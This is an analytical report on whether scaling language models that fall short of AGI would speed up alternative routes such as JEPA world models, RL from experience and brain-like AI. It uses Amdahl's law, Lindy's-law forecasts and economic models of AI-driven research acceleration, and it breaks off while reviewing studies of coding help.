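# Could scaling language models that fall short of AGI speed up other routes to AGI?

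## What the question means and which methods it concerns

A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that learns mainly by predicting the next word in a text. Training adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve these predictions. Current models also handle images and use software tools. After learning from text, they get further training in which people rate their answers, or a program checks their proofs and solutions to coding problems and rewards those that pass. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from the news site Transformer, credits this automatic checking with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding, but most of what the models learn still comes from human-made data. After training, developers freeze the parameters, so a model does not keep learning while in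 use.

Scaling means making LLMs more capable by using more computation, data and training, at rising cost. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. *Что будет после AGI* (ixbt.com, 2026) summarises an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, in which he estimates that effective computing for AI has grown tenfold or more a year over the past decade. "Effective" computing counts gains from more efficient algorithms as if they were extra hardware. Each year, better chips multiplied computing per dollar by about 1.5, and better training algorithms multiplied effective computing by a further 3 to 6. If the total was ten, spending grew by a factor of only about 1.1 to 2.2 a year.

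Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do, including learning new fields and running long projects unaided. The part about long projects is demanding. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, gives an example of what current AI cannot do: write a business plan, found the company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue, with no human stepping in. (Steven Byrnes works on the safety of future AI that would resemble the brain, and his own candidate for AGI comes up below.)

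LLMs could keep improving and still fall short of AGI. In a June 2026 note on an older essay, *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes compares this to the chess engine Stockfish. Each version easily beats the one before, but nobody expects the next to take over the world. LLMs could likewise get better at some things every year and stay bad at others that AGI requires. Such a model could not found a company, but it might become very good at writing code for people working on other routes to AGI.

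Nobody knows whether scaling language models will fall short of AGI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, believes that scaling LLMs alone will not reach human-level AI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. The publication Transformer, which reports both views, found little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Genewein lists continual learning, modelling the world, decision-making and forming new concepts as weaknesses, and he sees no consensus on whether existing architectures can fix them.

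### With and without further scaling

The question compares a world where developers keep scaling LLMs with one where, from tomorrow, nobody trains a more capable LLM, but the existing models still answer queries and the data centres still run. The effect of further scaling is how much earlier or later AGI arrives by some other route in the first world than in the second. Comparing the first world with one that never had LLMs would answer a different question.

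Suppose a robotics group would progress at a pace of 1 with no LLMs, 1.5 if it only ever had today's models, and 1.8 with the models that another decade of scaling would bring. The group would then be 1.8 times as fast as it would be without LLMs, but further scaling would account for only a factor of 1.2 (1.8/1.5). An experiment that compares people who have a model with people who have none measures the speedup relative to having no LLMs, which is the larger of the two.

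Whether scaling continues or stops now, other routes to AGI inherit what past scaling built. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, points out that five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, most of them spent on scaling up, and that a new method would not have to wait for this again. A frontier lab willing to bet on an idea from 2030 could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. Stopping now would not remove this advantage, at least until the chips wear out. The drawbacks of past scaling also remain in either case. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) complain that the field largely dropped their own approach, learning from experience, once text-trained models proved so much more general.

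Stopping LLM scaling would not only deprive researchers of better models but also free people, money and chips for other uses. Byrnes guesses that scaling and algorithmic progress currently trade off, so that holding back scaling would speed up algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten similarly expects that labs will not risk new paradigms while scaling LLMs still produces results, and that if it stops doing so, they will spend a few months trying existing proposals. Neither offers data for this. If they are right, further scaling could leave a rival method worse off on balance, even though the better models help its researchers. The effect of stopping would also depend on the reason for it, since a legal cap on LLM training might push investors towards the alternatives, while a general loss of faith in AI probably would not.

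### The main alternatives

A non-LLM method is an approach to AGI whose main source of intelligence is something other than training on human text.

LeCun's proposal rests on world models, which are learned models that predict how a situation will change, including in response to actions. His version, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), converts its input into a more abstract set of numbers, called an embedding, and predicts only the embedding of the part that is hidden from it. This lets it ignore unpredictable details, such as the individual leaves on a tree, that a video generator has to predict pixel by pixel. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as a move from "generative" to "predictive" learning.

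Meta's V-JEPA 2 shows how these steps work together. According to *V-JEPA 2* (2025), researchers trained an encoder of about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a second network on under 62 hours of robot footage to predict the next embedding from the current one and the robot's action. To move an object, the robot gets a picture of the goal. The system simulates candidate actions, picks those whose predicted result is closest to the picture, acts, and plans again. The review *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that this worked on Franka robot arms without data from those particular arms or training on the task.

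A system that can pick up objects is still far from being able to run a company, and LeCun's full design contains much more. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes six modules, including a world model, a cost module, an actor, and a configurator that sets up the others for each task. Current work is mostly on the world model. *RoboJEPA* (2026), for instance, keeps the V-JEPA encoder and replaces the small robot dataset with a large mixture of demonstrations. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, was still at the research stage in September 2026 and had disclosed no product plans, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*.

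David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, wants to use reinforcement learning (RL) to produce intelligence from scratch, without human examples. RL trains a system by trial and error, making behaviour that earns reward more likely. His AlphaZero learned chess without studying any human games and beat the chess engine Stockfish. LLM developers also use RL, but they apply it to a model already trained on human writing.

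Chess has rules that a computer can simulate and one unambiguous reward. Silver and Sutton concede that the RL agents of that period never moved from such closed problems to open-ended ones. They propose an agent that learns from a single stream of experience lasting months or years and acts through sensors and software as well as conversation. Its reward would come from measured consequences. A health assistant might earn reward when the user's resting heart rate improves, and a language tutor when exam results do. Today, an expert judges the advice before anyone has tried it. The agent would also learn a world model from its experience and use it to plan. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Silver's start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, intends to reach superintelligence through RL. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*,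 by its investors Huang and Lin, describes a stricter aim than the 2025 essay did, with no pre-training at all. Richard Sutton, Silver's co-author and former doctoral supervisor, has co-founded a separate company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience, according to Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

A neurosymbolic system combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. The symbolic half goes back to the AI of the 1970s, when researchers asked doctors how they spot bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The resulting program lacked whatever the doctors could not put into words. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who runs Unreasonable Labs, believes that human minds work by continually updating a graph of concepts, and he wants to join a language model to a symbolic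 procedure that can do something similar. The system would keep learning after deployment by adding and reconnecting concepts, while the LLM's parameters stay fixed. There is little evidence for this approach so far. The company's showcase was a strong, flexible, light 3D-printed sheet with a structure like a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's reporter and her editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced something similar that they thought looked passable, though neither is an engineer.

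In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes assigns more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, to a Learning Subsystem that learns from scratch. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that this part builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work. The rest of the brain, the Steering Subsystem, trains the Learning Subsystem from within. An AGI built this way would be an RL system with a learned world model. It would keep learning for as long as it ran, and somebody would have to design its reward function.

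Nobody knows what algorithm the cortex uses. Byrnes counts dozens of conflicting theories about its layers, and he calls the simulations behind some of them unimpressive toy models. He takes the cortex as proof that a suitable algorithm exists, and he expects it could train a human-level AGI on one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing that LLM training used in 2022. That estimate rests on his reading of the neuroscience, and no one can check it until somebody finds the algorithm. If it is right, giant data centres will matter very little to this route.

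### Distance from LLMs, and the trouble with hybrids

Astral Codex Ten describes AI methods as a family tree, with neural networks appearing in the 1950s, modern deep learning (networks with many layers) around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022, and models that reason step by step in 2024. Proposed routes to AGI can be classified by how recent an ancestor they share with LLMs, and three levels of distance are enough for most purposes.

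| Grade | What changes | What can carry over from LLM work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The network's architecture | Text data, training objective, test scores | A successor to the transformer that still learns from text |
| 2 | The training objective or the source of data | Deep learning and much of its hardware and software | JEPA; RL from experience |
| 3 | The learning method itself, which is no longer deep learning | General programming tools, perhaps little else | Byrnes's preferred brain-like algorithm; the symbolic half of a neurosymbolic system |

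Strictly, a grade 1 system is still an LLM, since human text remains its main source of intelligence. It belongs on the scale because "LLMs will never get there" can mean several things. A reader commenting on Byrnes's older essay distinguishes doubts about scaling up today's exact setup, about any transformer that learns by language modelling, and about language models with the transformer architecture. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to study new architectures. If that work succeeded, LLMs would remain a route to AGI, and the success would be weak evidence about grades 2 and 3.

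LeCun's alternative to LLMs still shares important methods with them. V-JEPA 2's encoder is a transformer, and every module in his six-part plan is differentiable, so the gradient-based training used for LLMs can train them too. Byrnes departs further from LLMs. He thinks AGI will most likely not use deep learning, and suspects he may be the only full-time researcher on AI risk who thinks so. But he also says that the kind of system he studies could turn out to be deep learning, which would move it to grade 2.

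The boundary between LLMs and other methods is unclear because some systems combine them. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) lists two such robot systems. VLA-JEPA adds JEPA-style prediction to a pretrained vision-language model, and JEPA-WAM has a predictor initialized with the parameters of Qwen, an LLM. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a world model that learned from text, images, video and 3D, generates what comes next as an LLM does, and improves with more computing. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), PAN 2, an open-source world model from Abu Dhabi, takes a starting scene and a written description of an action and generates a video of what may happen. Silver and Sutton would let an agent use LLM computations while it plans. Their example of learning from experience, the theorem-proving program AlphaProof, started with about a hundred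 thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million of its own.

LLMs are meanwhile becoming more like the other approaches. Their training includes more and more RL, and some researchers argue that they form world models without being explicitly trained to. In 2022, a team trained a small GPT model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that its internal activity represented the board. The evidence is mixed, because a later network gave nearly flawless driving directions for New York even though its internal map was full of nonsensical routes.

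One workable test of whether a hybrid counts as a non-LLM method is to imagine removing its text-trained part. Without Qwen, JEPA-WAM's designers could still train a predictor on visual and robot data; *V-JEPA Policy* trains its own from scratch. It is hard to see what Cao's system would have left to reason about without its language model. So the JEPA hybrids plausibly remain non-LLM methods, and current neurosymbolic products sit closer to LLMs than grade 3 suggests. AlphaProof could be classified either way, because the human proofs came first but its own outnumbered them a thousand to one. Other people will draw the line elsewhere and may reach a different answer. Anyone who counts most hybrids as non-LLM methods will easily find that LLMs contribute to non-LLM methods, since every such hybrid includes language-model parts or text training.

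### What would count as a significant speed-up

The question here depends on whether LLMs speed up research on non-LLM methods. People often confuse this with the claims that LLMs speed up AI work in general, such as writing and debugging code, and that they speed up research on LLMs. Most measurements concern those two claims.

The results may not carry over to other routes to AGI. An LLM researcher can change one thing, train a small model and check a familiar score, and much of that loop is easy to automate. Researchers trying to work out what the layers of the cortex compute have no such score, and those whose systems learn from physical robots have to wait for the robots. Silver and Sutton themselves think the slowness of real-world experience may act as a natural brake on AI's self-improvement. But JEPA and RL research involves plenty of ordinary programming, so help with code should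 carry over better than most other kinds of help.

LLMs could affect the alternatives through six channels:

- Coding help: LLMs write, test and debug the programs that human researchers need for their experiments.
- Automated search: an LLM proposes many variants of an architecture or learning algorithm, and a program tests them and keeps the best.
- Autonomous research: LLMs choose the questions, run the experiments and interpret the results, possibly to the point of devising the new method themselves (Byrnes expects no more than a useful tool, in the same category as Google).
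- Components: an LLM becomes a part of another system, or teaches it by supplying data, goals or rewards.
- Shared computing: other methods run on the chips, data centres and training software that companies built for LLMs.
- Money and talent: the success of LLMs attracts investors and researchers to the alternatives, or attracts them away, which economists call crowding out.

In this report, a speed-up counts as significant if it is a sustained doubling of the pace of non-LLM research or if it brings AGI by that route years closer. The baseline is the pace researchers would manage if scaling stopped and they had only today's models. A burst of progress on one benchmark doesn't count as sustained. Either condition can hold without the other. Doubling the pace saves only one year if two years of work remain, while a 1.3-times speed-up would take almost seven years off a thirty-year programme.

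## From faster research to an earlier arrival date

Nobody knows how many years of work a successor to LLMs still needs, so researchers can't get an arrival date by dividing that number by the speed-up. They can instead calculate how much faster a whole project goes when LLMs speed up part of it, and how much sooner a breakthrough comes when its date was uncertain to begin with.

### Speeding up part of the work

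Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. It works for research projects too. Let f be the share of working time that LLMs speed up, and s the factor by which that share gets faster. The rest takes as long as before, so the speed-up of the whole project, S, is

S = 1/((1−f) + f/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 40 of them spent on coding, and an LLM makes coding 5 times faster. Coding now takes 8 days and everything else still takes 60, so the project finishes in 68 days and S = 1.47. If the LLM wrote all the code instantly, the project would still take 60 days, and S would be only 1.67.

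Each further improvement in the LLM adds less. Speeding up coding 10 times instead of 5 raises S from 1.47 to 1.56. As long as coding is 40% of the work, no coding assistant can double the pace of research. If LLMs make tasks 5 times faster, they have to help with 62.5% of the work to double the pace.

The gain over today's models is smaller. If they already make coding twice as fast (S = 1.25), models that make it 5 times as fast would speed up research by a further factor of only 1.18 (1.47/1.25). The calculations below use 1.47 as the gain over today's models, which is generous.

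### Scarce chips and scarce ideas

Suppose researchers spend 30 of the 60 untouched days waiting for training runs and the other 30 deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If an LLM also halves the thinking time, the project takes 53 days, so S = 1.89. The training runs still take 30 days until someone buys more chips or designs experiments that need less compute. The wait may even grow, because faster coders will have more experiments waiting for the same chips.

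Coding assistants need chips as well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A small laboratory that rents its chips would pay for coding assistants from the same budget as its experiments.

Good judgement can partly make up for a shortage of chips, since a researcher who picks experiments well needs to run fewer. Economists call the measure of how easily one input can replace another the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it for computing and human labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings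 inconclusive.

S depends heavily on this elasticity. Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of one half, at which the slow stages limit how much the whole project speeds up. At an elasticity of 1, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case, the formula becomes S = s^f. If coding is 5 times faster, S is 1.47 under Amdahl's law and 1.90 under Cobb-Douglas. If coding is 100 times faster, the values are 1.66 and 6.3, and the Cobb-Douglas value has no upper limit as coding gets faster.

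When ideas are scarce, a group with ten worth testing will get through them sooner with an LLM, but after that it can only go as fast as it finds new ones. Cunningham and colleagues warn that human labour could become a bottleneck if AI agents lack research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying. They add that some improvements have natural limits. If the low-level code that drives a chip runs at 50% efficiency, better programming can at most double that.

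The mix will differ between alternatives. A researcher studying the cortex with small simulations spends little time waiting for chips and a lot of time thinking, so a single value of S for all non-LLM research would be misleading.

### Waiting at a constant rate

Suppose the needed breakthrough has a constant arrival rate, so that its chance is the same every year until somebody makes it. If the expected wait is w years, the chance of waiting longer than t years is e^(−t/w). With an expected wait of 15 years, the chance of a breakthrough within five years is 28%. If research then goes 1.47 times as fast, and the arrival rate rises in proportion, the expected wait falls to 10.2 years and the chance within five years rises to 39%. AGI is then expected almost five years sooner, which is enough to count as significant even though the chance within five years falls well short of doubling.

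Doubling research effort may yield fewer than twice as many breakthroughs, because groups duplicate each other's work and tend to try the most promising ideas first. If the arrival rate grows with the square root of effort, S = 1.47 multiplies the rate by 1.21, and the expected wait is 12.4 years.

LLMs might also draw researchers away from the alternatives (the evidence for this comes later). If 30% of the effort leaves, the remaining 70%, working 1.47 times as fast, does only 1.03 times as much work as before. A loss of about 32% cancels the gain entirely. This break-even point is the same whether the arrival rate scales with effort or with its square root.

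| Case (illustrative) | Arrival rate multiplied by | Expected wait | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further help | 1 | 15 years | 28% |
| Coding 5 times faster | 1.47 | 10.2 years | 39% |
| Instant coding | 1.67 | 9 years | 43% |
| Coding 5 times faster, square-root returns | 1.21 | 12.4 years | 33% |
| Coding 5 times faster, 30% of effort leaves | 1.03 | 14.6 years | 29% |

All of these cases assume the speed-up starts today. If the LLM that provides it takes another five years to build, the expected wait with S = 1.47 is 11.6 years instead of 10.2. This delay matters because scaling can draw people and chips away from other routes immediately, while its benefits to those routes come gradually.

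A constant rate also means that the expected wait never gets shorter. After ten years without a breakthrough, it is still 15 years. The rate should rise if researchers learn from failed attempts and fall if they run out of good ideas.

### The Lindy estimate

In May 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten estimated when the next AI paradigm will arrive without estimating how fast researchers work. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. LLMs and the transformer are nine years old, so he expects an equally revolutionary paradigm in another nine years. Modern deep learning is 16 years old, so he expects an advance of that size in another 16. He also gives a 25% chance that the LLM-sized advance comes within three years, and a 25% chance that the one the size of deep learning comes within five.

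These figures follow from one assumption, that we happen to be looking at the current paradigm at a random point in its reign. Say it has lasted a years and will last another T. The fraction already over, a/(a+T), is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. T is longer than t years exactly when this fraction is smaller than a/(a+t), and the chance of that is a/(a+t) itself:

P(T>t) = a/(a+t)

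Setting P(T>t) to one half gives t = a, so the median wait equals the paradigm's age. Setting it to three quarters gives the 25th percentile, t = a/3, which is 3 years for the transformer and 5.3 for deep learning. But the transformer's successor has a 10% chance of taking more than 81 years, and the average wait is infinite.

If research goes S times as fast, the next t years produce as much progress as S·t years at the old pace, so the formula becomes P(T>t) = a/(a+S·t). The median wait falls from a to a/S. For a successor to the transformer, S = 1.47 cuts the median wait from nine years to 6.1 and raises the chance of one arriving within five years from 36% to 45%.

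Choosing which past step to compare with matters far more than S does. The formula works with any landmark in Alexander's family tree of AI methods:

| Next step is as big as | Age in 2026 (median wait) | 25th percentile | Median wait if S = 1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 1.4 years |
| Chatbots (2022) | 4 years | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 6.1 years |
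| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5.3 years | 10.9 years |
| The multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 40 years |

Alexander picks the middle two rows because LeCun and other critics of LLMs usually think that AI went wrong with the transformer, and because he expects AGI to use deep learning anyway. Nine years is reasonable for JEPA or reinforcement learning from experience, which keep deep learning. Byrnes expects AGI to come from something other than deep learning, so his route needs at least the 16-year row. If the cortex's algorithm has little in common with any artificial network so far, the 59-year row might be right.

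In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, the rule's median forecast for deep learning would have been another nine years. By Alexander's dating, it took another 34. The formula gave a wait that long a 21% chance, so this doesn't refute the rule, but anyone who planned around the median would have expected deep learning 25 years too early.

The formula also estimates when the next step of a given size will arrive, whether or not that step leads to AGI. The transformer was such a step, and if it leads only to better LLMs, as we assume here, the next one might also fall short of AGI.

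Alexander calls Lindy's law a useful upper bound because he expects the wait to be shorter. He says that ideas may get harder to find, but that a growing field usually makes up for this, and that the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace. This growth shortens the wait considerably if the law is applied to research effort instead of years. If effort has grown by 25% a year since 2017 and continues to do so, and ideas have not become harder to find, the median wait for the next transformer-sized step is 2.8 years instead of nine. But the relevant researchers are those working on alternatives to LLMs, and Alexander counts everyone in AI. If most of the newcomers work on LLMs, his reason for calling nine years an upper bound is much weaker.

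### What the economic models can tell us

Two papers from 2026 model AI that helps improve AI, and their results would be useful here if they carried over to a new paradigm.

Nine economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR (an organisation that measures AI capabilities and assesses their risks) ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up without more people or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given level. Better algorithms alone made training a model to GPT-2's level 700 times faster between 2019 and 2026. In the economists' model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps researchers find still better algorithms.

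Whether this loop feeds itself depends on elasticities, which give the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

The economists set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts different models on one scale, and estimate the last factor at about 6.5. The middle factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index must make research more than about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than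 about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain at about 9% per point. They get this by spreading a fourfold productivity gain, which Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey, over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times among technical workers, which would imply only 2% to 4% per point. But Cunningham and colleagues also see signs that the gain per point is rising. In a research note published by METR, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

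*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models a whole economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Growth becomes explosive if two feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. One loop is technological, and the other is economic, because a richer economy can pay for more research. In a simple simulation where all software research and 5% of the work elsewhere are automated, output goes to infinity within six years.

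In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about this work, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that automating 13% of tasks in every sector is enough for explosive growth, and that automating 8% doubles the economy's steady growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods. These thresholds rest on the Cobb-Douglas assumption, under which the tasks that AI cannot do never hold up the rest. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and believe that such bottlenecks matter, but they also find that automating new tasks fast enough can offset their effect. Just above the threshold for explosive growth, the explosion could still take many decades.

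The two results do not really conflict, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether today's feedback is strong enough, while the six-year simulation starts at a point where software research needs no people.

Neither result gives a date for a new paradigm. The first problem is that economists measure algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. If LLMs never become AGI, no amount of computing gets them to that level, so their efficiency at reaching it is zero, however little computing they need to match GPT-2. A successful new method would raise that efficiency from zero to a positive number. No elasticity can describe this change, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

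The estimate of 6.5 has a similar problem, since it is the slope of a line fitted to existing models. Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 1* that different learning algorithms can turn computing into performance at quite different rates. In a well-known 2020 scaling paper he cites, transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, followed separate curves. A single measure of efficiency fits badly even among LLMs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pre-training algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scales, but only 1.5 at small ones.

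The economists recognize that one variable is too few, so one extension of their model separates narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. In another extension, an AI system needs two kinds of algorithm, and AI helps to improve only one of them. If the total compute required is the sum of what each kind needs, overall efficiency follows the same formula as Amdahl's law, and progress speeds up temporarily, until the kind that AI doesn't help to improve becomes the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing architectures.

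They have not yet combined the two extensions, but they describe what the combined version would look like. AI agents could improve steadily on benchmarks while remaining poor at the "major breakthroughs" that would let models learn efficiently in unfamiliar surroundings. They also allow that a narrow system optimizing for a benchmark score might happen to find an algorithm that learns from little data and keeps learning while in use. Such an algorithm would be close to the goal of many of the alternative routes to AGI.

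The network in the second paper could in principle include a separate sector for non-LLM research, with its own returns and share of automated tasks. In their column, Davidson and colleagues discuss three sectors: AI algorithms, computing hardware and the production of final goods.

The models can indicate how quickly LLMs will improve, and so how quickly s and f will rise. If non-LLM researchers use LLMs only for coding, with f at 40%, S stays below 1.67 however capable LLMs become. S can grow much larger only if LLMs help with more kinds of work. If LLMs make the work they help with 5 times faster, S is 2.3 when they help with 70% of the work and 3.6 when they help with 90%.

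### Forecasts with dates

In a podcast interview cited by Transformer, Hassabis gave roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are missing, but the odds came with no estimate of when those ideas would be found. Anyone who supposes that LLMs will never become AGI has already assumed that something is missing, so the only remaining question is how long it will take to find.

The number of missing ideas matters for S. Suppose two ideas are missing, the second builds on the first, and each has an expected wait of 15 years. The chance of having both within five years is 4.5%. A speed-up of 1.47 nearly doubles that chance, to 8.7%, and cuts the total expected wait from 30 years to 20.4. With a single missing idea, the same speed-up raised the five-year chance by only about a third. Research help therefore saves more years, and raises the small chance of an early arrival by a larger factor, when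 AGI is several steps away.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, from June 2025, Byrnes estimates "probably 5 to 25 years" and adds that nobody knows. He does not rule out five years because, by his count, it took that long to go from no LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. But he doubts that researchers will manage it in less, given where they are now. In support of the 25-year figure, he notes that a problem can be hard to solve even if the answer is simple, and that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, remains unsolved despite a long-standing million-dollar prize.

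The 15 years in the worked example is the middle of his range, but a constant arrival rate does not fit his view very well. It gives only a 53% chance of arrival between 5 and 25 years, and a 28% chance of arrival in the first five years, which he thinks is unlikely. Splitting the 15 years into two steps of 7.5 years each raises the chance of arrival within his range to 70%.

Byrnes also expects that once the new method does anything impressive, it will need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research and development, and at most about two years on the calendar, to become superintelligent. By his account, the scenario AI 2027, which assumes that LLMs become superintelligent, requires millions of person-years for the same stage. If he is right, LLMs could save at most about two years during this stage. Nearly all the benefit would have to come earlier, while the method still looks unimpressive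 and few people pay attention to it.

A critic who replied below the essay finds this implausible. The critic writes that the core of a modern LLM would fit in a 30-page guide, yet it took many years of work to get this far. The first useful version of a brain-like method might need a thousand times as much computing as a brain, and engineers would have to close that gap bit by bit. In that case development would take years and consist largely of engineering with measurable results, which is where LLMs should help most. So how much LLMs could speed up AGI depends partly on how it would arrive.

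Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, is very pessimistic about LLMs but slightly more optimistic than Byrnes about their successor. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) expects somebody to find a different approach in "5-15 years, at a rough guess", probably in the 2030s. He would count either "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture" or a completely new neurosymbolic system as a different approach. A tweak should be easier to find than the algorithm of the cortex, so his shorter range doesn't necessarily mean he expects faster progress than Byrnes does.

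| Forecast | Made in | What has to arrive | Range | Calendar dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruthenis | March 2025 | Any approach that works, including a modified LLM | 5–15 years | 2030–2040 |
| Byrnes, *Foom & Doom 1* | June 2025 | A new paradigm, probably brain-like | 5–25 years | 2030–2050 |
| Astral Codex Ten | May 2026 | A step as big as the transformer | 25% within 3 years, 50% within 9 | 2029, 2035 |
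| Astral Codex Ten | May 2026 | A step as big as deep learning | 25% within 5 years, 50% within 16 | 2031, 2042 |

The dates overlap a good deal, but this is weak confirmation. Byrnes and Ruthenis call their numbers guesses, and Alexander's come from a formula whose only information about AI is a few dates.

Some related forecasts don't address whether LLMs would speed up other routes to AGI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 60% chance, given by Jack Clark of Anthropic, that by the end of 2028 there will be an AI system able to build its own successor without help, but that successor could be a better LLM. A public wager on whether transformers will still lead the field on 1 January 2027 has less than three months to run. If transformers lost their lead to another architecture that also learns from text, it would show that a successor to the transformer can be widely adopted, but it would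 be weak evidence about world models or learning from experience.

We can fairly divide the Lindy estimate by S, because Alexander treats help from AI as an additional speed-up. Byrnes and Ruthenis both expect LLMs to keep improving and to serve as useful tools, so their dates presumably include some of the benefit already, and dividing them by S would count that part twice. If Byrnes's 15 years include a speed-up of 1.47 from further scaling, the wait without further scaling would be 22 years, assuming that nobody who stopped working on LLMs joined the search.

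## Coding help for human researchers

Suppose a researcher has an idea for an RL algorithm that keeps learning when its environment changes. She wants to test it on a simulated walking robot whose left leg gets heavier halfway through training. Her only help is a coding agent, a program in which an LLM reads and edits files, runs commands, looks at the errors and tries again.

She starts by reading papers, which the agent can summarise, and it can also get their published code to run. Clark's *Automating AI Research* cites scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can install a paper's code, run it and answer questions about the results. The best system completed about 21.5% of the hardest tasks in September 2024 and 95.5% in December 2025. So the agent can probably set up the older algorithms that hers has to beat. She still has to choose which of them make a fair comparison and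 decide whether the problem deserves months of work.

Then she needs the environment, which includes the simulated robot, its reward, and the moment when the leg changes. If she builds on a well-known simulator, an agent can write nearly all of this, along with the code that logs and plots the results. She has to check that the environment tests her idea, because if a heavier leg barely affects walking, every algorithm will seem to adapt well.

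The algorithm itself may be only a couple of hundred lines long, but it is the part with no published example to copy. She has to specify exactly how it updates the network, and people often work that out only while writing the code. If she leaves a gap in the description, the agent may well fill it with the standard method.

Bugs that crash a program are easy to hand to a coding agent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a routine upgrade that started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the crashes to a single debugging setting in about two hours, which would have taken a person two or three days. Bugs are harder to notice when the program keeps running. An RL program with a wrong sign in one term may still learn, only less well, so a researcher can mistake a good idea with a bug for a bad idea. The agent can test for such bugs if the researcher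 gives it a tiny problem whose answer she already knows.

The agent can run the experiment overnight with dozens of settings and random seeds, restart any runs that fail and tabulate the scores. The simulations still take time, though the agent may be able to speed them up, since speed is easy to measure. In a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model, Claude Mythos Preview made a small training program run about 52 times as fast. If the new algorithm has won on seven seeds out of ten by morning, it may be better, or the researcher may have tuned it more carefully than its rivals. According to Anthropic, people are still better than Claude at judging which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

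### What the studies measured

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is the cleanest experiment on coding help. METR recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, who supplied 246 real tasks averaging two hours each. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

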